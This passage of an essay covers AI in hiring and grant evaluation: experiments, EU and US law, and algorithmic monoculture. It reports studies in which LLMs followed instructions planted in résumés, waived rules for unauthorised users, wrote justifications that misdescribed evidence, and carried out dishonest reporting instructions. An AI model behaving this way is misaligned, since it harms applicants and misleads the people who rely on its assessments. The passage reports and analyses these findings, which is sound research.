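The example also has trouble meeting the last requirement. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who thinks public services are stable partly because officials have different moral outlooks and correct each other. If one prompt replaces 30 reviewers' readings of "feasible", the funder loses some of that variety. It might still gain overall, because its old reviewers may have been slow or inconsistent. Schmitz and Bryson offer no way to measure the trade-off, and they haven't tested the framework in an agency.

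### Who may waive a requirement

A division of responsibility has to hold when colleagues ask for exceptions. In their second experiment, Roy and colleagues tested whether the four models from their résumé study respected limits on who could change a hiring rule. In one test, a user who lacked the authority asked the model to waive a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist them.

When the instructions contained the hiring rule but didn't specify who could change it, the models complied about 65% of the time. Explicit permission rules cut this to about 6%. Marking the user's text so the model could distinguish it from the employer's instructions reduced it to about 1%.

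Much of the 65% seems to be the employer's responsibility. A model can't detect that a recruiter lacks a permission if nobody has given it information about permissions, and a new assistant might make the same mistake. In the remaining 6%, the model broke a clear rule. A vendor should have to explain that, although the employer could have found the problem by testing.

The employer could also get to 6% by banning all exceptions, but that would block legitimate ones. Roy and colleagues therefore also tested rules that gave some roles more authority than others. With these rules and the marked text, three of the four models carried out every authorised request, and all four complied with unauthorised ones much less often.

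Applicants can try to influence the model too, by placing instructions in a résumé. Without protection, three of the models frequently followed them. One kept doing so even after it was warned and the résumé's text was marked as untrusted, so an employer shouldn't rely on a prompt to enforce permissions. Roy and colleagues say the surrounding software has to establish who the user is and control consequential actions. For example, it could refuse to advance a candidate without an administrator's approval, whatever the model recommends.

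Even with perfect enforcement, an administrator with full permission can improperly waive a requirement for a friend. Roy and colleagues treat the legitimacy of the authority as a separate question, and they didn't test misuse by authorised users or attackers who adapt when an attempt fails.

### Waivers and findings of merit

Roy and colleagues also examined the models' justifications, comparing 2,191 pairs of assessments in which the model's ordinary decision was the opposite of what the staff member or applicant wanted. The attempt to change the decision succeeded in 93 pairs, and the justification had a new defect in all 93. When the decision stayed the same, a new defect appeared in only 8 of 2,098 pairs.

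A result of 93 out of 93 is close to what one should expect. The candidate's qualifications hadn't changed, so an accurate account of them would still have supported the original decision. To justify the reversal, the model had to misdescribe the evidence or give reasons that contradicted its own verdict. In one published example, it changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and gave an explanation to match.

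That kind of defect is the most worrying for accountability because the record looks normal. A manager who reads only the verdict and the reasons will find that they agree. To notice the problem, the manager has to read the résumé or see the assessment the model produced before anyone interfered.

An authorised exception can cause the same confusion without any wrongdoing. Suppose an administrator waives the SQL requirement for a backend engineer because the employer will provide training. The record should show that the résumé contains no evidence of SQL, and who waived the requirement, when and why. If the entry is only "SQL: met", the candidate still gets the interview, but the interviewer won't know that the candidate needs training. Because the waiver isn't recorded, another applicant without SQL can't ask why they didn't get the same exception, and nobody can later question the administrator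 about it.

Recording corrections of the model's errors together with changes made for policy reasons makes the model harder to evaluate. For example, a funder's officers might reinstate 30 proposals, 10 because the model misread them and 20 because the funder wants more projects on small languages. If the record gives only the total, the model appears to have made 30 mistakes. The funder may then replace a model that was reading proposals fairly well, when it should have stated its policy on small languages in the call for proposals.

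Roy and colleagues recommend that institutions keep separate records of the source evidence, the assessment of qualifications, any authorised intervention and the final decision. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such records help reviewers catch more errors. Even if they don't, they would let an appeals committee ask about each part individually.

### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also delegate a judgement because they want a result they would be embarrassed to produce themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied a simple version of this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Those who had to give it explicit rules cheated less than those who could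 choose its training data or set a general goal between accuracy and profit. Fewer than a fifth of those who set a goal were honest.

Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language for either an LLM or another person. They didn't consistently request more cheating from LLMs than from people, but the LLMs were much more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the LLMs' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

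These experiments apply only partly to evaluation. A die roll has a true value, so the researchers could tell when a report was false, whereas a manager who raises a candidate's score from six to eight can always claim to have reconsidered. The participants also gained directly from each lie, while a programme officer usually gains nothing from a rejection. We can learn little from the results about honest mistakes, which probably account for most bad verdicts.

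These findings are more relevant when someone at the institution has a stake in the outcome, such as a manager with a favourite candidate or an agency under orders to make cuts. A vague instruction like "Find the candidates who fit our culture" can produce a shortlist that the manager would never have dared to specify, much as the participants got high numbers by setting a goal. The finding about compliance also matters, because a model is less likely than a human assistant to refuse a manager's request for a false assessment. A human assistant might also tell someone about the request, and Schmitz and Bryson count whistleblowing and the questioning of instructions among the things that public bodies depend on their staff for. An institution that replaces the assistant with a model should therefore keep the manager's prompts and have someone outside the manager's team read them.

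## What the law requires of an institution that delegates

Most of the safeguards described so far are optional, but the law requires some of them, mainly for decisions about individuals. European data protection law gives people rights against a decision because it was automated, whereas an American job applicant usually has to show that the decision was discriminatory.

### When a score counts as the decision

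Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

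Article 22 may apply even if an institution's staff "only take the score into account". The German credit agency SCHUFA relied on a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

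The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The German court had also found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. SCHUFA had therefore made a decision when it produced the score, even though it was the bank that refused the loan.

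The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it, because banks generally don't have the information needed to do so.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders use it. An institution therefore needs to know how often a bad score leads to a rejection. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, reviewers reinstated 46 of the 122 flagged proposals, so a flag led to rejection 62% of the time, which is hard to call "almost all cases". If an officer approves 297 of 300 recommended rejections, the figure is 99%, and the model has probably made the decision. The judgment sets no percentage, so cases in between are uncertain.

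The Court ruled on a score that one company sells to another. If a funder runs its own model, the question is whether its staff really take part in the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Article 22 allows AI screening in some cases. According to the same guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated first sift before it can offer anyone a contract. The employer must then give rejected applicants the safeguards. Only individuals have these rights, so a researcher applying for a fellowship may be able to invoke them, but a company bidding for EU funds can't.

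### What the institution has to explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with how much a person can find out about an automated assessment of them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency later gave her a score and other information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. All it told her about its method was that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which didn't explain the refusal.

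An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula, and the value it had assigned to CK for each factor. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse its owner from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

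The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company claiming this protection must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

An employer that uses an LLM judge could produce the suggested kind of explanation by experiment. It could add SQL to an applicant's résumé, have the model score each version 20 times, and tell her that her average score rose from 64 to 72. Asking the model for its reasons is easier but probably not enough, because those reasons may not describe the procedure actually applied.

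US administrative law may require less of public agencies. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, argues that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining in general terms how an algorithm works and showing that it has been validated. He compares this to fining a company for storing food at the wrong temperature, where the official has to show that the thermometer is accurate but doesn't have to explain how it works. The comparison is weaker for evaluative judgements, because Coglianese would validate an algorithm against the existing process, and for grants that would only show that the algorithm agrees with past panels.

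Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an institution bases on output from certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision significantly affects a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply to an employer whose recruiters weigh the score against other evidence. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

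### What oversight the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, admitting and assessing students, and evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if its vendor calls it "preparatory". Research grants aren't on the list, so the algorithm at "la Caixa" and the Estonian trial are probably outside the duties for high-risk systems.

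Article 14 is mainly about how the vendor designs the system. The design must allow the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the Act's term for the institution that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

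The Act doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs for each case. An officer with 72 seconds per file could have the training and authority to overrule the model and still not have time to read the application. "Support" arguably includes enough time, but an institution that wants to save money will probably read the word more narrowly. The Act also doesn't require deployers to show that their reviewers catch mistakes, although studies of human oversight suggest that reviewers often miss them.

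These duties do not yet apply to hiring, education or benefits. The Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

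The Omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate European Commission proposal, published in November 2025, would let institutions rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would make automated screening easier for employers to justify, but they would still owe applicants the safeguards.

### Whether the vendor can be liable

The most important American case about vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 without success, and that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* quotes Workday's reply that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and look only at qualifications. No court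 has yet ruled on the facts.

The rulings so far are about which claims can go ahead. In July 2024 the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it had acted as the employers' agent, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). If the allegations were true, employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software, which did more than apply their criteria "in a rote way".

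Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

In May 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). At this stage, he only had to plausibly allege a common policy. The order describes a Workday tool that compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone, and that employers can turn the tool off. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision even if it can't reject anyone automatically.

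Workday then argued that federal law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact by age. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but Lin rejected it in a March 2026 ruling covered by HR Dive.

In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that a vendor is directly liable under this law for its own part in an employer's regulated activities, so the applicants don't first have to establish that the employers are liable. The applicants allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California, which could extend the law to applicants in other states. Lin struck out one applicant's new race claim and a theory about Workday's own recruitment because the applicants had added them without permission.

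In the latest ruling, on 6 July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the decision on age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In September, the applicants asked for class status on their age, sex, disability and race claims (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). In November, Workday asked the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they can't show it used the tools on all of them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

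According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants now claim that rejection rates differed from expectation by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and by more than 15 for women. Differences of that many standard deviations would practically rule out chance, but they don't show how large the gap in rejection rates is. With a million applicants in each of two groups, rejection rates of 90.0% and 90.8% would be about 19 standard deviations apart. That gap of 0.8 percentage points is small, but it would still matter because it would mean 8,000 more rejections in one group.

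The figures alone also can't establish that the software caused the gap, since employers may have set different requirements or made biased choices themselves. The applicants point out that many rejections arrived at night or at weekends. This suggests automation, although an employer could also schedule emails about decisions a recruiter made during the day.

SCHUFA and Workday both said that they only supply information and that their customers decide. In each case the court asked what influence the output had on those decisions. The Court of Justice relied on a finding that low scores almost always led to refusals. Judge Lin has only ruled that the applicants may try to prove something similar.

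### The UK and the American states

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules, in force since February 2026, that generally allow significant automated decisions if the institution provides safeguards. The institution must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

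These rules apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. In judging this, an institution must consider how far the decision results from profiling. Someone who approves every low score without looking at the application would probably not count as meaningfully involved. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

Since January 2026, Illinois's amended human rights law has barred employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to give notice that they are using it. The law doesn't entitle applicants to an explanation or a review of the decision.

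In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. From January 2027, privacy regulations will add duties for larger businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in decisions such as hiring. These businesses will have to give notice, explain the system's logic and the outcome on request, and in some cases let people opt out. Human review exempts a system from these privacy rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The state's law of September 2026 covers firing decisions made by AI alone, so it doesn't help rejected applicants.

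Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it in 2025, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027.

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue, but applicants can't count on the federal government to sue on their behalf.

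### One rejected applicant

Suppose a 52-year-old software engineer applies to a large private company. A vendor's model grades her application "low", and the recruiter opens only those graded "strong" or "good". She receives a rejection the same evening. The table shows what she could ask.

| Her question | In the EU | In California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did a model assess me? | The employer has to tell her if the decision falls under Article 22, and under the AI Act from December 2027 | The employer has to give notice from January 2027 if the model replaced human judgement |
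| What data do you hold about me? | The employer, under the GDPR | The employer, under state privacy law |
| Why was I graded "low"? | The employer has to explain the procedure and principles it applied | The employer has to explain the logic and outcome from January 2027, on the same condition |
| Will a person look at my application? | Yes, if Article 22 applies | She has no general right to this |
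| Was it discrimination? | An equality body or court, usually in a claim against the employer | The state's Civil Rights Department or a court, in a claim against the employer and perhaps the vendor |

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies, because a "low" grade always leads to rejection. The applicant should write to the employer first, since a hiring vendor usually processes applications on the employer's instructions and may refer her back to it. In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency had made scores for its own business, so OQ could make her request to it directly. An employer whose contract doesn't require the vendor's help could, like the banks in that case, be unable to explain a grade it relied on.

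Suppose the employer tells the applicant that the model found no evidence of SQL. If her résumé lists SQL under another name, she can point this out, and a person has to consider her objection. In California she could email the same objection, but the employer could ignore it.

A rejected applicant would need evidence about other applicants to win a discrimination claim in California, because her own rejection can't show a pattern. A vendor's records might supply that evidence, which is one reason the Workday case matters to people who have never used Workday's software. She may also never learn what part the model played in her rejection. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

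### Whether the criteria were right

Now suppose the engineer has never used SQL, but the job doesn't need it. The explanation she received is accurate, and so is the model's reading of her résumé. Under Article 22 she can contest the decision, and a person must look at the case again, but that person may apply the same requirement. None of these rules gives her a general right to have someone review whether the employer should have asked for SQL.

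Under American discrimination law, an employer may have to show that a requirement is related to the job and consistent with business necessity if it excludes, for example, far more women than men. But an applicant can force this review only by first showing the unequal effect, so a pointless requirement that harms every group equally does not have to be justified in this way.

German law has a stricter test for credit scores, and the Court of Justice quotes it in the SCHUFA judgment. A scientifically recognised statistical method must show that the data behind a score are relevant to predicting the behaviour in question. This comes close to requiring construct validity. However, the court that referred the case seriously doubted whether the provision was compatible with the GDPR. A bank can test relevance by checking who repays, but a funder has no comparable test for "excellent and feasible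 research".

The funder could therefore give the leader of the small-language project every safeguard in Article 22 without changing her project's score. It could tell her exactly how its model interpreted "feasible", let her respond, and have a well-trained officer read the whole proposal. The project would still get zero out of nine if the officer also applied the readiness rubric.

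## Effects that appear only across many decisions

Most of the legal rights of rejected applicants concern a single decision, and so do most reviews of a model's judgements. A reviewer compares the model's assessment with the application and decides whether the rejection was justified. The file doesn't show whether other employers rejected the same person because they use the same model, how the applicant would have written for a human reader, or whether the officer who approved the rejection would have caught a mistake two years earlier, when officers still read every file.

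### When employers share a model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many institutions use the same or similar models, so that their errors coincide. Suppose five employers each reject 60% of applicants at the screening stage, and 1,000 people apply to all five. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, so about 78 people are rejected by every employer. If all five use the same model with the same cut-off, they all reject the same 600 people. If three share a model and cut-off while the other two decide independently, there are only three independent decisions, so the chance is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and about 216 people are rejected by every employer.

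In all these cases, each employer lets 400 applicants through, and the average applicant passes two of the five screenings. Someone who audits the employers one at a time will find the same pass rates whether all five reject the same 78 applicants or the same 600.

Some overlap is a good sign. Competent employers who want similar things will often reject the same weak candidates, even if they have never heard of each other. The worry is about mistakes, because a model that misreads one applicant's career will misread it for every customer. (LLMs are a partial exception, since the same system can score one CV differently on different days.)

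Institutions that buy models from different vendors may still get many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially similar, even when the models came from different companies.

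### How a better tool can produce worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can lower the overall quality of the people hired, even if it judges candidates more accurately than each employer does.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can draw up its own ranking or use a vendor's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a ranking must on average be better than the second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there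 is some more accurate vendor's ranking that each firm is better off using whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

An invented example illustrates the result. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm. The firms' own rankings follow a standard model of error, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. Such a ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. The vendor's tool is slightly more accurate. Each wrong pair makes a ranking 0.46 times as likely, so the tool puts the best candidate first 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

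| | The other firm ranks for itself | The other firm uses the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm ranks for itself | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the tool | 1.277 | 1.236 |

In both columns the firm does better with the tool, so both firms will use it and average 1.236 points. If both had kept their own rankings, they would have averaged 1.241.

When both firms use the tool, the one that hires second has to take the tool's second choice, whereas if they rank separately it often gets its own first choice, based on a new evaluation of the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a single committee with two posts to fill is in the same position. Under their first condition, it should fill one post, then meet again the next day to rank the candidates afresh before filling the other.

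The loss in the example is less than half a percent, and it disappears once the tool picks the best candidate 61% of the time. Price of anarchy results, which compare the outcome when each firm acts in its own interest to the best possible outcome, also suggest that the damage is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. So the theorem shows that a more accurate tool isn't necessarily better for everyone, but it gives little reason to expect large losses.

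Manish Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics overstate the problem with monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates under three arrangements. A single tool that averaged many independent estimates picked the best candidates. Separate tools did almost as well, and an ordinary shared tool did somewhat worse. On this view, an ordinary shared tool does worse because it relies on a single estimate. A group of funders could average several models' scores, though this will help less if the models make the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining many tools is practical, since someone has to pay to build them all.

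They take more seriously the objection that a shared model may stop everyone from learning. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far. When everyone saw the same results, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. Society identified the better option more often when people were split into groups that couldn't see each other's results. The same could happen with grants. If one funder's model undervalues interview-based research and another's doesn't, the first funder will eventually learn from the second's projects what it has been missing. If both use the same model, there may be no such projects to learn from.

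### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of monoculture in real hiring. It uses records from the vendor pymetrics covering December 2018 to December 2022, when about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

These systems assessed applicants through online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability. They weren't LLMs and didn't read CVs. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored at least 0.5 got a "recommend"; on average, 41.8% scored lower. Employers made the final decisions, but a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so the researchers treat "do not recommend"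 as a rejection.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. To find out how much of this could be chance, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often a group of randomly picked applicants, each applying for a different position, would all be rejected. The actual rate of rejection from every position was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. These figures are rougher than the researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

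The 4% figure that has attracted attention represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions. The figure for four positions is more reliable because it represents roughly 3,600 of 35,712 people. 84% of applicants applied only once, so the data can't show what would have happened to them elsewhere.

Repeated rejections could arise in two ways. Much more often, different models judged the same performance, because pymetrics stored the results of its games and reused them for up to 330 days. Very few applicants were instead judged by the same model twice, which could happen because 42 models served more than one employer. An applicant to two employers that shared a model would get the same score from both. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, describes this rare case as what happens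 whenever two companies use pymetrics.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants who were rejected everywhere they applied was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess of such applicants in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

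This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants' CVs were designed to be about equally appealing, which gave the companies little reason to agree on who was worst. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak ones. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people who failed everywhere would have been good at the jobs. The study therefore shows that rejections by one vendor's models are correlated, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

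The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which gave usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers looked at models that had screened people with overlapping applications. Applicants who picked at random from those would need to apply for 25 jobs to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

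### Racial disparities that averages hide

The study also found racial disparities that disappear when all the employers' results are combined. An audit of the combined results can therefore miss them, while an audit of a single employer can't detect repeated rejections across employers.

US regulators use a "four-fifths rule". They may investigate when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group and the gap is statistically significant. Over all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The first figure is 90% of the second, so the vendor passes. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, quotes Sarah Bana's explanation of how this can mislead. A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced. With invented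 numbers:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 55 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.10 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.73 |
| Both together | 95 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.90 |

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed a disparity against Black applicants that met the regulators' test, and 5.3% showed such a disparity against Asian applicants. The first group of positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and the second received 15% of those from Asian applicants.

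The 26% counts all Black applicants who applied for an affected position, including those who got a recommendation, so it is not the share the models wrongly rejected. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have been recommended, or about 7% of the total. For Asian applicants the figure is 29,320, or about 4%.

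Only 40% of applicants stated their race. A disparity of this kind can start an investigation but doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The cause is also uncertain, since the games didn't ask for names or CVs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race, though she told Smith this was not a causal finding. She added that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who are probably not very diverse. A single employer with its own model could have the same problem, so these disparities aren't evidence against monoculture as such. The shared vendor adds a pooled audit that every client can cite. The official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms seems to call for such pooling.

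Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics researchers had found no disparities that would prompt scrutiny, but they reported only the combined figures.

### When repeated exclusion wrongs someone

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, explains why repeated rejections might matter morally. It argues that an arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong the person it affects. An employer who turns someone down for a silly reason is being foolish, but the next employer will probably have different quirks. When many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same data, one arbitrary reason can exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities, and nobody can justify an exclusion of that size. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness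 to the algorithms so that the same people don't lose every time.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If the five employers in the earlier example hire one person each, 995 of the 1,000 applicants miss out whether or not the employers share a model. A person who comes second at one firm can be first in line at the next. Hedden and Raghavan see little value in getting past the screening if it doesn't lead to a job. Creel thinks an applicant whom the algorithm screens out never had a chance, but they compare the applicant to a sports team that misses the playoffs, which still had a chance of the title when the season began.

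When a shared model rejects one applicant, someone else still gets the job. This is a good answer to the claim that shared models cause unemployment. It is less convincing against Creel and Hellman, whose complaint is about a particular person who keeps being rejected for a bad reason, because hiring someone else does little to help that person.

Hedden and Raghavan consider whether the same people would lose year after year. They think a decent algorithm would prevent this by responding to new qualifications and recent work, and they treat a system that ranks applicants only on things they can't change as a caricature. But the vendor pymetrics came fairly close to such a system for most of a year at a time, because it didn't let applicants replay its games during that period. Someone who played badly in January could still be losing jobs over it in the autumn, even if they had practised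 since.

If every funder's model treats "feasible" as "ready to start", every funder rejects the project on news in a small language, and because the number of grants is also fixed, other projects get the money. Whether this wrongs the project's team seems to depend on where the criterion came from. If three funders had each announced that they wanted quick results, all three could reject the project and still have a reason to give the team. If the criterion came from a model's training and none of the funders chose it, the case is much closer to the one that worries Creel and Hellman.

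### Applicants who write for the model

People also change what they submit depending on who they expect to judge it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with people who expected a human assessor. They did this because they believed AI values analytical qualities. When the researchers prompted people to question that belief, the effect shrank and sometimes reversed.

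Suppose a hospital wants to hire nurses who are calm and kind. An applicant who has sat with dying patients might write about that for a human reader, but write about her record-keeping instead if she expects an AI to read her application. The AI would then read the application correctly and score it low on kindness. An auditor who compares the score with the application would find nothing wrong, because the applicant left out the evidence.

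The law increasingly requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI, so the hospital can't avoid this effect by keeping quiet. But the effect comes from applicants' guesses about what the AI favours, so it might help to state the criteria in the same notice. A sentence saying that the hospital is looking for examples of comforting patients would correct the guess for applicants who read it.

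Institutions adapt to measurement as well. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how US law schools responded to a magazine's annual ranking. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, because the scores counted towards a school's position. Some moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count. The ranking was also partly self-fulfilling, because it included a reputation survey, and respondents who knew little about a school could go by its previous rank.

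Law schools knew the formula and got a new result every year, so they could adapt quite precisely. A job applicant usually gets a rejection with no score and has to guess. Adaptation to AI is therefore less effective at first, but perhaps also more wasteful, since applicants trying to suit the model may hide real strengths that it would have rewarded. Mari Moora's worry that Estonian researchers would start writing to fit the algorithm's assumptions applies even if they guess those assumptions wrong.

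Monoculture can make this kind of effort more worthwhile. Suppose an applicant to five employers has one free weekend. She could learn a useful skill, which would add 4 points to her score at each employer, or polish her CV to suit a particular model, which would add 10 points wherever that model is in use. The skill would add 20 points in total whichever models the employers use. The polishing would add 10 if each employer uses a different model, and 50 if they all use the one she targeted. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a theoretical model with this logic, but add that polishing can be worthwhile even when the employers' models differ, because an applicant may need only one job. They also note that a shared tool that averages many separate assessments would be harder to game.

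### Models that prefer their own writing

In a LinkedIn survey reported by Money Talks News, 81% of people who looked for a job in 2025 had used AI to help write their CVs and cover letters. An employer's model may therefore be judging text that the same model wrote.

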